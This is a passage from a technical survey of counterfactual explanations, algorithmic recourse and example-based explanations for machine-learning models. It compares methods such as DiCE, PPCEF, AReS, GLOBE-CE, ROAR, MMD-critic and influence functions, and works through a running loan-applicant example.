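On four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten. Gradient search from random starting points produced many duplicates or failures on one of the datasets. DiCE's counterfactuals were also more varied, by a factor of up to eleven on loan data, but they were further from the original case. However, *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that as few as 68% of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid on a hospital triage dataset with default settings.

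Mothilal and colleagues also tested how much a set of counterfactuals reveals about the model near a case. They predicted the model's decision on new cases by checking whether each was closer to the original case or to one of the counterfactuals. With at most ten counterfactuals, this rule was about as accurate as LIME's linear model, which used 5,000 invented cases.

**Prototypes.** Van Looveren and Klaise pull the search towards a *prototype*, a typical case from the target class. In the simplest version, the prototype is an actual case near the original that the model already places in that class. The objective gains a term

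$$\theta\,\lVert x' - \text{proto} \rVert^2$$

where θ sets the strength of the pull. Suppose an approved applicant close to Ana earns 45 and owes 8. If the objective contains only this term and the squared distance from Ana, then θ = 1 puts the answer halfway between the two applicants, at an income of 42.5 and a debt of 11.5. That scores 19.5, just too low. With θ = 2 the answer is an income of 43.3 and a debt of 10.3, which scores 22.7. The search needs the model only to check the decision, which saves a great deal of computation when nobody has access to the model's derivatives.

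On images of handwritten digits, adding the prototype term to a basic search cut the average search time from 13.1 to 3.1 seconds. It also made the results more plausible, but less sparse. Van Looveren and Klaise describe these results as more "interpretable", but they measured this with *autoencoders*, networks that compress a case into a short code and rebuild it. A counterfactual scores well if a network trained on the target class rebuilds it better than one trained on the original class. That is a reasonable test of plausibility, but it doesn't show that people understand the results better.

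**Generative models** learn what real cases look like and can produce new ones. With an autoencoder, the algorithm can search among the codes instead of the features, then decode the best one into a case. Because the network has learned to rebuild real cases, its output usually resembles them.

A *normalizing flow* transforms simple random noise into realistic cases through a series of reversible steps. Reversing the steps gives the *density* at any point, which measures how common cases like it are. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, use this in a method called PPCEF:

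$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + \lambda\,\bigl[\max(0.5 + \epsilon - p(y' \mid x'),\, 0) + \max(\delta - p(x' \mid y'),\, 0)\bigr]$$

The first term in the brackets is zero once the model's probability for the desired class passes one half by a small margin ε. The second is zero once the density among cases of that class reaches δ, which Wielopolski and colleagues set at the median for the training data. When a counterfactual meets both conditions, only its distance from x is left to minimize. This rule moved Ana's debt from 10 to 7.3 in the bell-curve example.

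A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from data. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025) adds noise to the original case and then removes it step by step, using the classifier's gradient to push each step towards the desired class. During the search, the method represents a categorical feature such as loan term as a set of soft weights, one for each possible value. At the end, it picks the value with the largest weight.

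On four datasets, Zhang and colleagues' method produced valid counterfactuals in 94% to 99% of cases. Gradient search in the style of Wachter and colleagues produced the closest counterfactuals, but they were valid in only 57% to 73% of cases. Some of that gap may arise because Zhang and colleagues ran the older methods with a software library's default settings.

### Why the best counterfactual can be out of reach

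None of these methods is guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys which models allow a fast exact search, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

For a linear model or a single decision tree, an algorithm can quickly find the smallest change to Ana's application that would get it approved. Each approving leaf of a tree covers a box of possible applications, so the algorithm can find the point in each box nearest to Ana's application and choose the closest of these. For common neural networks and ensembles of trees, the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also yield fast algorithms for many other problems for which none is known. Requiring the change to be plausible can make the search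 hard even for a linear model, if a neural network judges plausibility.

Finding a nearly optimal answer is also hard. Artelt and colleagues prove that for neural networks with one hidden layer, ensembles of trees and nearest-neighbour models, no fast algorithm can guarantee an objective value within any fixed multiple of the best one, or even within a multiple that grows exponentially with the size of the model. The result assumes that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. The proofs construct models that encode logic puzzles, so an algorithm with such a guarantee would also solve the puzzles.

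These are worst-case results for yes-or-no features, and a lender's model may be much easier to search. Limiting how many features can change also makes the search easier. With 30 yes-or-no features there are more than a billion possible applications, but only 4,525 differ from Ana's in one, two or three features, so a computer could find the best sparse counterfactual by checking them all. For continuous features like income and debt, the general question is still largely open.

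A lender that uses a complex model shouldn't tell applicants that a suggested change is the smallest possible unless it has proved this for their case. A search that finds no counterfactual doesn't prove that none exists. Artelt and colleagues suggest aiming for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the best one. Developers who need the best one may have to choose a simpler model.

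### One explanation for many people

A regulator may want to know whether women have to change more than men to get a loan, which is hard to tell from many individual counterfactuals. *AReS* (actionable recourse summaries) condenses them into a short set of rules. In *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) use two-level rules, where the outer condition describes a segment and the inner rule gives the change. For the lender, one rule might be "Among employees: if income is at least 40 and debt is at least 15, reduce debt to 10 or less."

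The algorithm builds candidate conditions from combinations of feature values that often occur together. It then looks for a set of rules that covers many refused applicants, rarely prescribes a change that fails, and requires small changes to features that are easy to change. Limits on the number and length of the rules keep the set readable. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's tests, the prescribed change worked for 40% to 100% of refused people, depending on the data and the model.

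In a user study, 21 people tried to spot a model's bias against one racial group. About 90% of those who saw AReS rules noticed it, against 20% of those who saw averaged individual explanations. The test favoured AReS because the biased model was itself a set of two-level rules. When the biased model was a neural network, the figures were 89% and 44%, and with logistic regression the two methods tied at 89%.

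A rule that prescribes the same change for everyone in a group can prescribe too little for some people or too much for others. Suppose three refused applicants would need to cut their debts by 5, 10 and 1 to be approved. If all three cut 5, one would still be refused, and if all three cut 10, the other two would cut far more than they need to.

*GLOBE-CE* fixes only the direction of the change and lets its size vary:

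$$x'_j = x_j + k_j\,\delta$$

Here δ is the shared direction, such as "less debt", and k_j is the smallest step that works for person j. All three applicants now get the loan, with an average cut of 5.3. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) finds the direction by trying many changes of equal size and keeping the one that works for the most people. It then calculates each person's step. An auditor can compare how large a step men and women need in the same direction.

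That comparison is reliable only if the steps are close to the smallest possible. If the search does worse for women, for instance because there are fewer of them in the data, the comparison will show a bias that the model doesn't have. It can also hide a real one. The hardness results make this a serious worry for complex models, since an auditor usually can't tell how much larger the steps are than they need to be.

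*GLANCE* uses a small number of actions to summarize counterfactuals for groups. According to *GLANCE* (2024), the candidate actions can come from various local methods. Its main experiments used a version of DiCE that changes features at random and checks whether the decision flips. *T-CREx* produces rules that describe a region where the model gives the desired output, such as "income at least 40 and debt at most 10". *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) classifies *T-CREx* as both local and global, because such rules can serve one person or a whole population.

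### How do the methods compare?

Researchers usually test their own methods on data, models and measures they choose themselves. In July 2026, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues published a benchmark in *CEL* that runs the same tests on 14 methods across 18 datasets. Ten of the methods are local, two are global and two work on groups. Thirteen of the datasets are for classification and five for regression.

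Furman and colleagues split each dataset into five parts and test on each in turn. For every split, they train the models to be explained, which for classification are a logistic regression and a neural network. They then fit a normalizing flow to the training data, using the model's predictions as labels, and generate counterfactuals for the test cases outside the target class. They measure validity, distance, the share of features changed, density under the flow and running time.

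Most of the local methods achieved perfect validity, so the main differences lay elsewhere.

| Local method | How it searches | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | Gradient search | Close to the original, under 1 second | Sometimes implausible |
| CADEX | Constrained adversarial search | Closest to the original | Sometimes implausible, less valid on mixed data |
| DiCE | Diverse sets | Fewest features changed | Only moderately plausible |
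| CEGP | Prototypes | Few features changed | Slowest, at 474 seconds |
| CCHVAE | Autoencoder | Valid and plausible, about 12 seconds | Changes more features than DiCE |
| PPCEF | Normalizing flow | Valid and plausible | Changes more features than DiCE |
| SACE | Adapts actual cases | Stays closest to the real data | Far from the original |

No method was best on every measure. The seven local methods in the main classification comparison had average running times ranging from about 12 seconds for CCHVAE to 474 seconds for CEGP. Van Looveren and Klaise had presented CEGP, their prototype method, as fast, but they had compared it with the same search without prototypes.

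PPCEF's plausibility results deserve some caution. The benchmark measures plausibility with a normalizing flow, and PPCEF uses one to find its counterfactuals, so the test closely matches what the method optimizes. Two of the benchmark's authors, Furman and Zięba, also helped create PPCEF. CCHVAE did well without this advantage. However, its validity was near-perfect in this benchmark but only 61% on census data in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which used a different model and the default settings.

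For regression, Furman and colleagues compared only two methods for raising each prediction by 20% of the outcome's range. Both missed the target by about the same amount, but Wachter and colleagues' method took 7 seconds, compared with the other's 70, and gave more plausible results.

Methods for whole populations varied much more in validity. On the Adult census data, AReS reached a validity of 0.17, so the changes it suggested failed for about five people in six. Furman and colleagues attribute this to AReS looking for one fixed change that suits everybody. But Rawal and Lakkaraju describe AReS as able to give different rules to different segments of the population, so the low score may partly reflect how the benchmark set it up.

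GLANCE, which works on subgroups, matched the high validity of local methods. It also reached near-perfect validity when Furman and colleagues ran it with everyone in a single group, and so did GLOBE-CE. Letting the size of the change vary from person to person may therefore matter more than the subgroups, which Furman and colleagues credit for the result. The subgroups did let GLANCE change fewer features, but a change that suits the middle of a group can push people at its edges into unusual combinations of feature values. T-CREx rarely succeeded, but when it did, its counterfactuals were closer and more plausible than GLANCE's.

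### Too many right answers

Ana would get the loan with any income at least 20 more than twice her debt, so she has infinitely many valid counterfactuals. Showing her several is useful because she may be unable to earn more but able to repay some debt. Wachter and colleagues recommend a varied set because a single counterfactual may mention only facts that a person can't change, even when changing other facts would work. Whether acting on a counterfactual would get her the loan also depends on causes in the world and on whether the lender retrains its model.

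Somebody has to choose which counterfactuals Ana sees. Every valid counterfactual is true of the model but reveals only part of what the decision depends on. The lender could steer her towards her income or her debt just by changing the distance measure, and she would have no way of noticing.

Reasonable restrictions on the search can also hide important facts. Telling people to change their race is useless, so a developer will normally hold race fixed. Race will then never appear in the counterfactuals as something to change, however much the model relies on it. Mothilal and colleagues let race vary, and one of their counterfactuals showed that a defendant would have got bail if he had been white. An auditor therefore needs to search without the restrictions that make counterfactuals useful as advice.

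Many of the algorithms also start from random points, so two applicants with identical records can receive different advice. Mothilal and colleagues see a similar problem with generating different people's counterfactuals under different search settings, and they use the same settings for every case. A lender could go further and fix the distance measure, the limits and the random starting points before anyone applies. The choice among valid answers would still be somewhat arbitrary, but the lender couldn't tailor it to the applicant.

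## Does it work to act on a counterfactual explanation?

Suppose Ana learns that she would have got the loan with a debt of 10, so she repays 5 and applies again. The explanation was true of the model that refused her, but whether it was also good advice depends on whether she could afford the repayment, what else changed in her life when she made it, and whether the lender still uses the same model.

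*Recourse* means helping people reverse a decision that went against them. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) describes it as providing both explanations and recommendations. Most methods in the previous section produce explanations, which people often treat as recommendations.

### Changes a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, search only among changes that the person could make. For Ana, the problem is

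$$\min_{a \in A(x)} \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) \ge 20$$

where a is a list of changes to her features and A(x) is the set of changes open to her. Some features, such as place of birth, can't change at all. Others can change in only one direction, as age and the number of degrees a person holds can only go up. If Ana can't earn more and can repay at most 3, her best possible score is 40 − 2 × 12 = 16, and she has no recourse. For a linear model, an optimization solver can prove this. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *RecourseBench*, a comparison of 27 recourse methods, note that solver-based methods can guarantee the best answer but often become extremely slow on large datasets or deep networks.

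Even with the search limited in this way, the advice may still be bad. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations and principal reasons*, list several assumptions behind such advice. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action, but "debt falls to 10" leaves open whether Ana should sell her car or skip her pension payments. Another is that the spread of the data shows how hard a change is. The scaled distance in the previous section made a raise of 10 look easier than a repayment of 5 only because incomes vary more. A third is that the change won't affect the rest of a person's life, though a second job might harm Ana more than the loan would help her. A fourth is that the model will stay the same.

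### Changes that cause other changes

An ordinary counterfactual is a new row of data in which any value can change while the others stay fixed. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) shows how this goes wrong when a lender looks at income minus spending and people who earn more also spend more.

The same can happen to Ana. Her counterfactual was an income of 50 with her debt still at 15. Suppose she borrows another 0.25 thousand for each extra thousand she earns. With an income of 50 she would owe 17.5 and score 15, so the lender would refuse her again. She would need an income of 60, which would take twice the raise in the counterfactual. If she borrowed 0.5 thousand or more for each extra thousand, no raise would be enough.

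*Causal recourse* therefore recommends an action instead of a new row of feature values. It uses a causal model, which describes which features affect which others. The method sets the features Ana would act on, computes how every feature downstream of them would change, and then checks whether the lender would approve her.

The causal model is hard to get. Plečko and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a full specification in most applications. A diagram of which features affect which is easier to draw, but even with plenty of data it usually isn't enough to determine what would happen to one particular person. People also change between attempts. In another of their examples, a student fails an exam, attends office hours and retakes it two weeks later. Her ability is much the same, but her sleep and stress may not be, so nobody can calculate her second score exactly, even with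 a perfect model of the first attempt.

### Improving the applicant or only the application

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, compare three kinds of advice. Their main example is a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for a programming job. The model has learned that good candidates tend to have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. With L̂ for the model's decision, L for whether the applicant is really qualified, and c for the cost to the applicant, the definitions are

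$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Nearest counterfactual:} \quad & \min_{x'} c(x, x') \;\; \text{subject to} \;\; \hat{L}(x') = 1 \\
\text{Causal recourse:} \quad & \min_{a} c(x, a) \;\; \text{subject to} \;\; P(\hat{L} = 1 \mid x, do(a)) \ge t \\
\text{Improvement-focused recourse:} \quad & \min_{a} c(x, a) \;\; \text{subject to} \;\; P(L = 1 \mid x, do(a)) \ge t
\end{aligned}$$

Here do(a) means carrying out action a and letting its consequences follow, and t is the required chance of success. A rejected applicant could install a tool that posts trivial code to GitHub every day. This satisfies the definitions of a nearest counterfactual and of causal recourse, because the model would then accept the applicant. It fails the improvement-focused definition because the applicant would be no better at programming. Similarly, Ana could borrow 5 from her sister to clear a recorded debt. Her score would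 rise to 20, but she would be no better able to repay the lender.

### How advice can defeat itself

Inflating a GitHub account works if only one applicant does it, but it can stop working for everyone if many do. Suppose 100 applicants have busy accounts, 80 of them are good programmers, and the company interviews anyone with at least a 60% chance of being good. It rejects another 100 applicants, of whom 20 are good, and they all install the tool to make their accounts look busy. The company now sees 200 busy accounts, only 100 of which belong to good programmers. A retrained model estimates a 50% chance for each applicant, so the company rejects everyone, including the 100 it used to accept. If the rejected applicants had instead earned a degree that made 80 of them good programmers, their chance of being good would have been 80%, well above the company's cutoff.

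König and colleagues call advice *performatively valid* if the best possible retrained model would also accept everyone whom the current model would accept after following the advice, however many of the new training cases are people who followed it. They prove that advice is performatively valid if a company that already knows an applicant's new features would learn nothing more about whether the applicant is qualified by finding out what the applicant did to get them. GitHub activity doesn't meet this condition, because anyone who learned that a tool had produced it would think the applicant less likely to be qualified.

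They also prove that, if no hidden factor affects several of the variables at once, advice can become invalid in only two ways. Either the advice tells people to change an *effect* of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, or the model's decision about each person, or the advice they get, depends on such an effect.

Advice to get a degree can fail because the model also uses GitHub activity. In König and colleagues' example, half the applicants have a degree. All of these have busy GitHub accounts, and 55% are qualified. Among applicants without a degree, 45% are qualified, and only those 45% have busy accounts. The company accepts anyone whose profile gives at least a 50% chance of being qualified, so it rejects only the people with neither a degree nor a busy account, who lack the drive to do well on their own. If they all earn degrees, only 18% become qualified, but they now have the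 same profile as the original graduates. Once they make up a fifth of the data, only 43% of people with that profile are qualified, so the retrained model rejects everyone who has it. Advice based on each person's own chance of becoming qualified could avoid this, because 18% is too low to justify recommending a degree.

Advice to change only causes stays valid under certain conditions. One is that the hidden influences on each applicant are drawn again at random before the next attempt, as with the weather or the choice of exam questions. Another is that those influences stay the same and the equations linking the features have one of several common forms, such as linear effects plus random noise. The improvement-focused method is valid in these cases, but the other two are still not guaranteed to be.

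König and colleagues then simulated the whole process in five artificial settings and one based on college admissions data, where the model predicts first-year grades. In each setting, one feature caused the outcome and another was an effect of it. Rejected applicants followed the advice exactly, and the researchers retrained the model on data in which these applicants made up a third of the cases. The table shows how many percentage points these applicants' acceptance rate fell, averaged over ten runs. The causal recourse column is for the version that estimates effects for each individual.

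| Setting | Nearest counterfactual | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, added noise | 94 | 93 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplied noise | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, added noise | 88 | 87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplied noise | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| Cubic | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| College admissions | 81 | 81 | 0 |

These very large drops show what can happen, not how often it happens. König and colleagues deliberately made the effect easier to change than the cause, so the nearest counterfactual and causal recourse always recommended changing the effect. Real applicants would also follow advice less faithfully. The nonlinear setting with multiplied noise shows that even advice to change an effect can remain almost as effective after the model is retrained.

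They recommend advising people only on changes that would improve their qualifications. This seems right where the causes are known, as they may be for a programming job. A lender would first have to find out which of the features it uses cause people to repay, and it can't learn that from its records of past loans alone.

### When too many people follow the advice

Even people who honestly improve can be refused if places are limited. In *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, Altmeyer and colleagues observe that most work on recourse considers one person at a time in a world that doesn't change. Suppose Ana's lender can fund only 100 loans, and the hundredth-best applicant scores 20. If Ana and 30 others raise their scores to exactly 20, most of them will still be refused. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) describes earlier work that used the prisoner's dilemma to illustrate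 this kind of conflict.

Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, proposes choosing whom to advise and what score to recommend together, accounting for how the threshold will move. In experiments on synthetic and real data, giving each person a separate target made the advice more likely to work, but following it took more effort. A common target generally offered a better trade-off between effort and success when a low or medium success rate was enough. A lender using this method would have to leave some rejected applicants without advice, which may be hard to defend to them.

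### When the model changes

Lenders also retrain their models for reasons unrelated to recourse. A counterfactual that barely crosses the decision threshold is the most likely to stop working, because a slight change to the model can reverse the decision.

The usual remedy is to plan for the worst model within some range. A method called ROAR does this by solving

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \ell\bigl(f_{\theta + \delta}(x'), 1\bigr) + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

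where θ stands for the model's current parameters, Δ is the set of changes to them that the method allows for, and ℓ is small when the model approves. If retraining could move the lender's weight on debt anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5, Ana should plan for 2.5. With an income of 40 she would then need a debt of 8, since 40 − 2.5 × 8 = 20. She would have to repay 7 instead of 5, and the advice would still fail if the weight rose to 3.

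Ahmed and colleagues tested seven methods designed for robustness. They generated counterfactuals for a neural network trained on German credit data, then checked them against a network trained on a corrected version of the same data. For six of the methods, between 34% and 76% of the counterfactuals were valid on the new network. ROAR fell from 90% to 68%, and TReX, which offers a probabilistic guarantee, fell from 100% to 70%. Only LARR stayed at 100%, but it produced no valid counterfactuals in a test with another neural network on criminal records from the COMPAS data. Each test used at most 50 people, so small differences between the methods mean little.

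Robust counterfactuals can require much larger changes. On a second credit dataset, again with a neural network, ROAR's counterfactuals were almost ten times as far from the original applicants as those from Wachter and colleagues' method (1.58 against 0.17). They changed all 20 features instead of about 8 and were nearly six times as far from the nearest real cases, which makes them much less plausible. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ROAR because it succeeded for every applicant, while the older method succeeded for only 70%, probably the easier ones. RBR, another robust method, also succeeded for everyone and changed every feature, but at a distance of only 0.38.

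### When equally good models disagree

The lender might also replace its model with another from the Rashomon set, the collection of models that predict about equally well. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how well counterfactuals hold up across seven models of different kinds, including a random forest, a neural network and two sorts of boosted trees. The predictions of such models tend to differ most where there are few training cases, so the paper's method, DensityFlow, steers each counterfactual towards regions where cases with the desired outcome are common. It finds these regions by training a classifier to tell real cases from random noise.

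| Dataset | DensityFlow: validity | Distance | BetaRCE: validity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 90% | 1.60 | 75% | 2.61 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 73% | 1.18 | 59% | 1.41 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 76% | 1.81 | 77% | 1.64 |
| Blood (donation) | 66% | 1.53 | 29% | 1.57 |

Validity here is the average share of counterfactuals that the models accept. BetaRCE's probabilistic guarantee covers only mild changes to one model, and these seven models differ much more than that. DensityFlow has no comparable guarantee. Even its counterfactuals failed about a quarter to a third of the time on three of the four datasets.

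DensityFlow did better than BetaRCE on both validity and distance for three datasets, so robustness doesn't always require a greater distance. Within DensityFlow, however, a stricter definition of a common region raises both validity and distance. Tan and colleagues also warn that some groups are rare in historical data. Steering everyone towards common cases could give members of those groups advice that suits other people better.

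### Who has to change more?

Some groups may have to change more than others to get the same decision. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), this can happen without any intent to discriminate, because groups differ in their features and so lie at different distances from the model's threshold. Even when rejected people in two groups have to change by the same amount on average, the overall burden on the groups can differ. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that members of a group with a lower acceptance rate need recourse more often. If refused applicants in both groups have to repay an average of 5, but the lender refuses 20% of one group and 60% of the other, the average burden per applicant is 1 in the first group and 3 in the second.

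Making a model's decisions fairer doesn't reliably make recourse fairer. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) generated 3,357 counterfactuals on five datasets, with three kinds of model and three search methods. They measured how much more the disadvantaged group had to change on average, and counted the gap as zero if that group had to change less. Giving some training cases more weight, a standard way to even out acceptance rates, tended to widen the gap. Repeating or dropping cases near the threshold worked better, and Cavus and Yardimci present it as a good way to get both kinds of fairness. But it can overshoot. With logistic regression on the Adult data, it took women with high incomes from 0.93 to 1.77 times as likely as men with high incomes to get the favourable prediction.

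The search method affected the gaps between groups more than the kind of model did. Copying the nearest accepted person in the data produced the largest gaps, probably because small groups have fewer accepted members to copy. An evolutionary search, which generates candidates and improves them over many rounds, brought the gaps in distance and in the number of changed features close to zero. A lender could therefore reduce unfairness in its advice without changing its model. The evidence is still limited, because the statistical tests compared only five datasets and one of these had just 14 rejected people in the disadvantaged group.

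The algorithm in *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) searches for up to five actions that work about equally often for two groups. On the Adult data, the actions worked for at least 97% of each group. On data about Alzheimer's disease, individually chosen actions worked for 87% of one group and 83% of the other. Requiring the same number of widely effective actions for both groups made these rates nearly equal but lowered them to 61.6% and 61.1%.

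The Alzheimer's example also shows how easily researchers can overlook the difference between causes and effects. The features that Ezzeddine and colleagues treat as changeable are scores for memory and everyday functioning. These look like effects of the disease, so coaching patients to score higher could improve the prediction without improving their health.

### Poor advice can still be a good explanation

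The original counterfactual is still true despite these failures. Ana's lender would have approved her with a debt of 10, even if it has since retrained its model. The explanation can still alert her to a mistake in her record, even if repaying 5 would have been bad advice. A rejected programmer who learns that posting to GitHub every day would have changed the decision can reasonably complain that the company relies on a poor signal, even though posting every day would be a waste of time.

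The two purposes can conflict. A debt of 8 is a safer target for Ana, but it explains the lender's refusal less accurately, because 10 would have been enough. A lender could give her both figures and say what each is for. *From Explanation to Recommendation* (2022) likewise separates finding the right recommendation from explaining it, and suggests that user studies may favour other forms of explanation over counterfactuals.

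### Has anyone followed real applicants?

No study discussed here followed people who acted on a counterfactual explanation and applied again. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) says the field still lacked evaluation on real users, partly because it is hard to recreate a decision that people feel has treated them unfairly. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) says there was no known public dataset on real recourse. It adds that the standard example, a bank telling a refused applicant what to change, doesn't seem to exist outside the research literature. The closest equivalent is the list of reason codes that US lenders use. One of these is "too many bankcards with high balance compared to credit limit", which doesn't specify how many cards is too many.

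The gap remained in 2026. Plečko and colleagues developed methods for learning from records of the same people before and after they act, but had to simulate both the before and after data, using a causal model fitted to data on 10,459 applicants for home equity loans. Even real records would need careful handling, because accepted applicants have no reason to act and only some of the rejected ones will try. A lender could start by recording what it advised each person to do, whether the person did it, and what happened to the next application. To find out whether the advice made people better borrowers, it would also have to track whether they repaid.

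## Which examples show what a model has learned?

*Example-based explanations* use real cases from the data, unlike most counterfactuals. Some show which cases the model treats as typical, and others show which training cases most affected a particular prediction. The two kinds can select completely different cases, because the training cases with the most effect are often unusual.

### Similar cases

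The simplest method is to show Ana her *nearest neighbours*, the past applicants most similar to her. Ana has an income of 40 and a debt of 15. Suppose Ben had an income of 50 and the same debt, so he scored 20 and got the loan. Carla had the same income as Ana but owed 19, so she scored 2 and didn't get it. Carla is nearer to Ana by Euclidean distance (4 against 10). But if the lender divides each difference by the feature's typical spread, 15 for income and 5 for debt, Ben is nearer (0.67 against 0.8). As with counterfactuals, the lender can change the explanation by changing the distance measure.

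Neighbours fully explain a prediction if the model makes it by looking them up, but for any other model they show only that two cases look alike. Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend counting two cases as close if the model processes them in a similar way. Similarity measures of this kind exist for ensembles of trees, but researchers still have to adapt the idea to neural networks for tabular data.

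### Prototypes and criticisms

A few well-chosen *prototypes*, or typical cases, can summarize a whole dataset, but they hide whatever is unusual in it. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, therefore add *criticisms*, the cases that the prototypes represent worst. Their method, MMD-critic, looks for prototypes whose distribution matches the data. It measures the mismatch by the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

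$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j)$$

Here x₁ to xₙ are the cases, z₁ to z_m are the prototypes and k measures how similar two cases are. The first term penalizes prototypes that resemble each other, and the second rewards prototypes that resemble many cases. The third doesn't depend on the prototypes.

Suppose seven applicants have debts of 8, 9, 10, 19, 20, 21 and 35, and similarity is 1 for equal debts, 0.5 for debts that differ by 1, and 0 for larger differences. The best pair of prototypes is 9 and 20, which has the lowest MMD², 0.15. The pair 9 and 10 gives 0.47, because the two are similar to each other and neither is similar to any of the higher debts.

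To find criticisms, the method compares each case's average similarity to the data with its average similarity to the prototypes:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j k(x, z_j)$$

This is 1/7 − 0 = 0.14 for the debt of 35 and −0.04 for each of the other four cases that aren't prototypes, so the applicant who owes 35 is the criticism.

These formulas do not involve a model. To learn about its model, the lender could find separate prototypes for the applicants the model approves and those it refuses, or check what the model predicts for the criticisms. Kim and colleagues tested their prototypes by giving each new case the label of the nearest one, and this simple classifier was competitive with the alternatives.

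### Networks that compare parts

A *prototype network* makes such comparisons part of the prediction itself. The best-known design, ProtoPNet, classifies images. It turns each patch of an image into a numerical code and compares the codes with prototypes learned in training, which correspond to patches of training images. The score for class c is

$$\text{score}_c(x) = \sum_j w_{cj} \, \max_p \, s\bigl(h_p(x), u_j\bigr)$$

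where h_p(x) is the code of patch p, u_j is a prototype, s is a measure of similarity and w_cj is a weight. Suppose the prototypes for a woodpecker are a red crown with a weight of 2 and a barred wing with a weight of 1. If the best matches in a photo have similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, the woodpecker score is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3 = 2.1.

Unlike a concept bottleneck model, this network doesn't need people to label concepts. Its explanation is still incomplete because it shows that two patches have similar codes, but not why they are similar. Karolczak and Stefanowski mention an adversarial study of an image classifier that characterized a bird species by car reflectors.

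### Are prototypes neglected for tabular data?

Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that prototypes should accompany attributions for tabular data. They are most enthusiastic about *prototypical parts*, which are combinations of a few features, each restricted to a range of values. For example, an income between $15,000 and $25,000 with a debt above $5,000 might represent financial instability.

Their paper contains no new experiments, so its case depends on the work it cites.

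| Claim | Support | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| People sort things into categories by comparing them with a typical example | Rosch's theory of categories | Psychological theory |
| Prototypes let people judge a prediction quickly and easily | Kahneman's distinction between intuitive and analytical thinking | Psychological theory |
| A prototype that looks wrong makes people think harder | A study of other ways to reduce over-reliance on AI | Analogy with an experiment |
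| People prefer examples to attributions | A user study on images, text and audio | Experiment, but not on tables |
| Prototypical parts make a classifier easier to interpret | A user study of such classifiers | Experiment, but not on tables |
| A case far from every prototype is unlike the training data | The geometry of the data | Argument |

Karolczak and Stefanowski also cite experiments in which attributions misled people, but those experiments don't show that prototypes would have done better. The researchers concede that the cognitive benefits are largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings.

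They favour prototypical parts because, they say, people can't take in a whole row of 500 columns at a glance. But they also say that no existing network can find such parts in tables in general. Columns have no natural neighbours, as pixels do, and the few existing attempts need hand-picked examples, ignore the features' values or serve a single field. Nobody can yet properly test the method with the strongest theoretical case.

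The geometric claim is easier to check. The applicant who owes 35 is far from both prototypes, even though she is in the data. So a large distance can simply mean that a case is rare, especially when there are few prototypes.

### Which training cases caused a prediction?

The *influence* of a training case is the change in a prediction when somebody removes that case and refits the model:

$$\text{influence}_i(x) = f_{-i}(x) - f(x)$$

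The simplest model always predicts the mean of its training values. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, it predicts 4. Without the 10 it predicts 2.5, so the 10 has an influence of −1.5. Removing the 1 raises the prediction to 4.75, an influence of +0.75. The 4 is the only value with no influence, but a search for the value closest to the prediction would pick it.

A lender whose model trains in one second could refit it without each of 10,000 applicants in under three hours. For a large network, refitting even once may cost too much. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an approximation from statistics, the *influence function*:

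$$\theta_{-i} - \theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i, \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and z_i for the case to remove. The gradient ∇L is the rate at which the loss on that case changes with the parameters. H, the *Hessian*, measures how sharply the average loss curves, and so how much changing the parameters would raise the loss on the other cases. Multiplying the result by the gradient of the loss on a test case gives the estimated effect of the removal on the test case's loss.

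For the mean, the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and H is 1, so the estimated change is −6/5 = −1.2. The true change is −1.5, so the estimate is a fifth too small. With 1,000 values, the estimate would be 0.1% too small.

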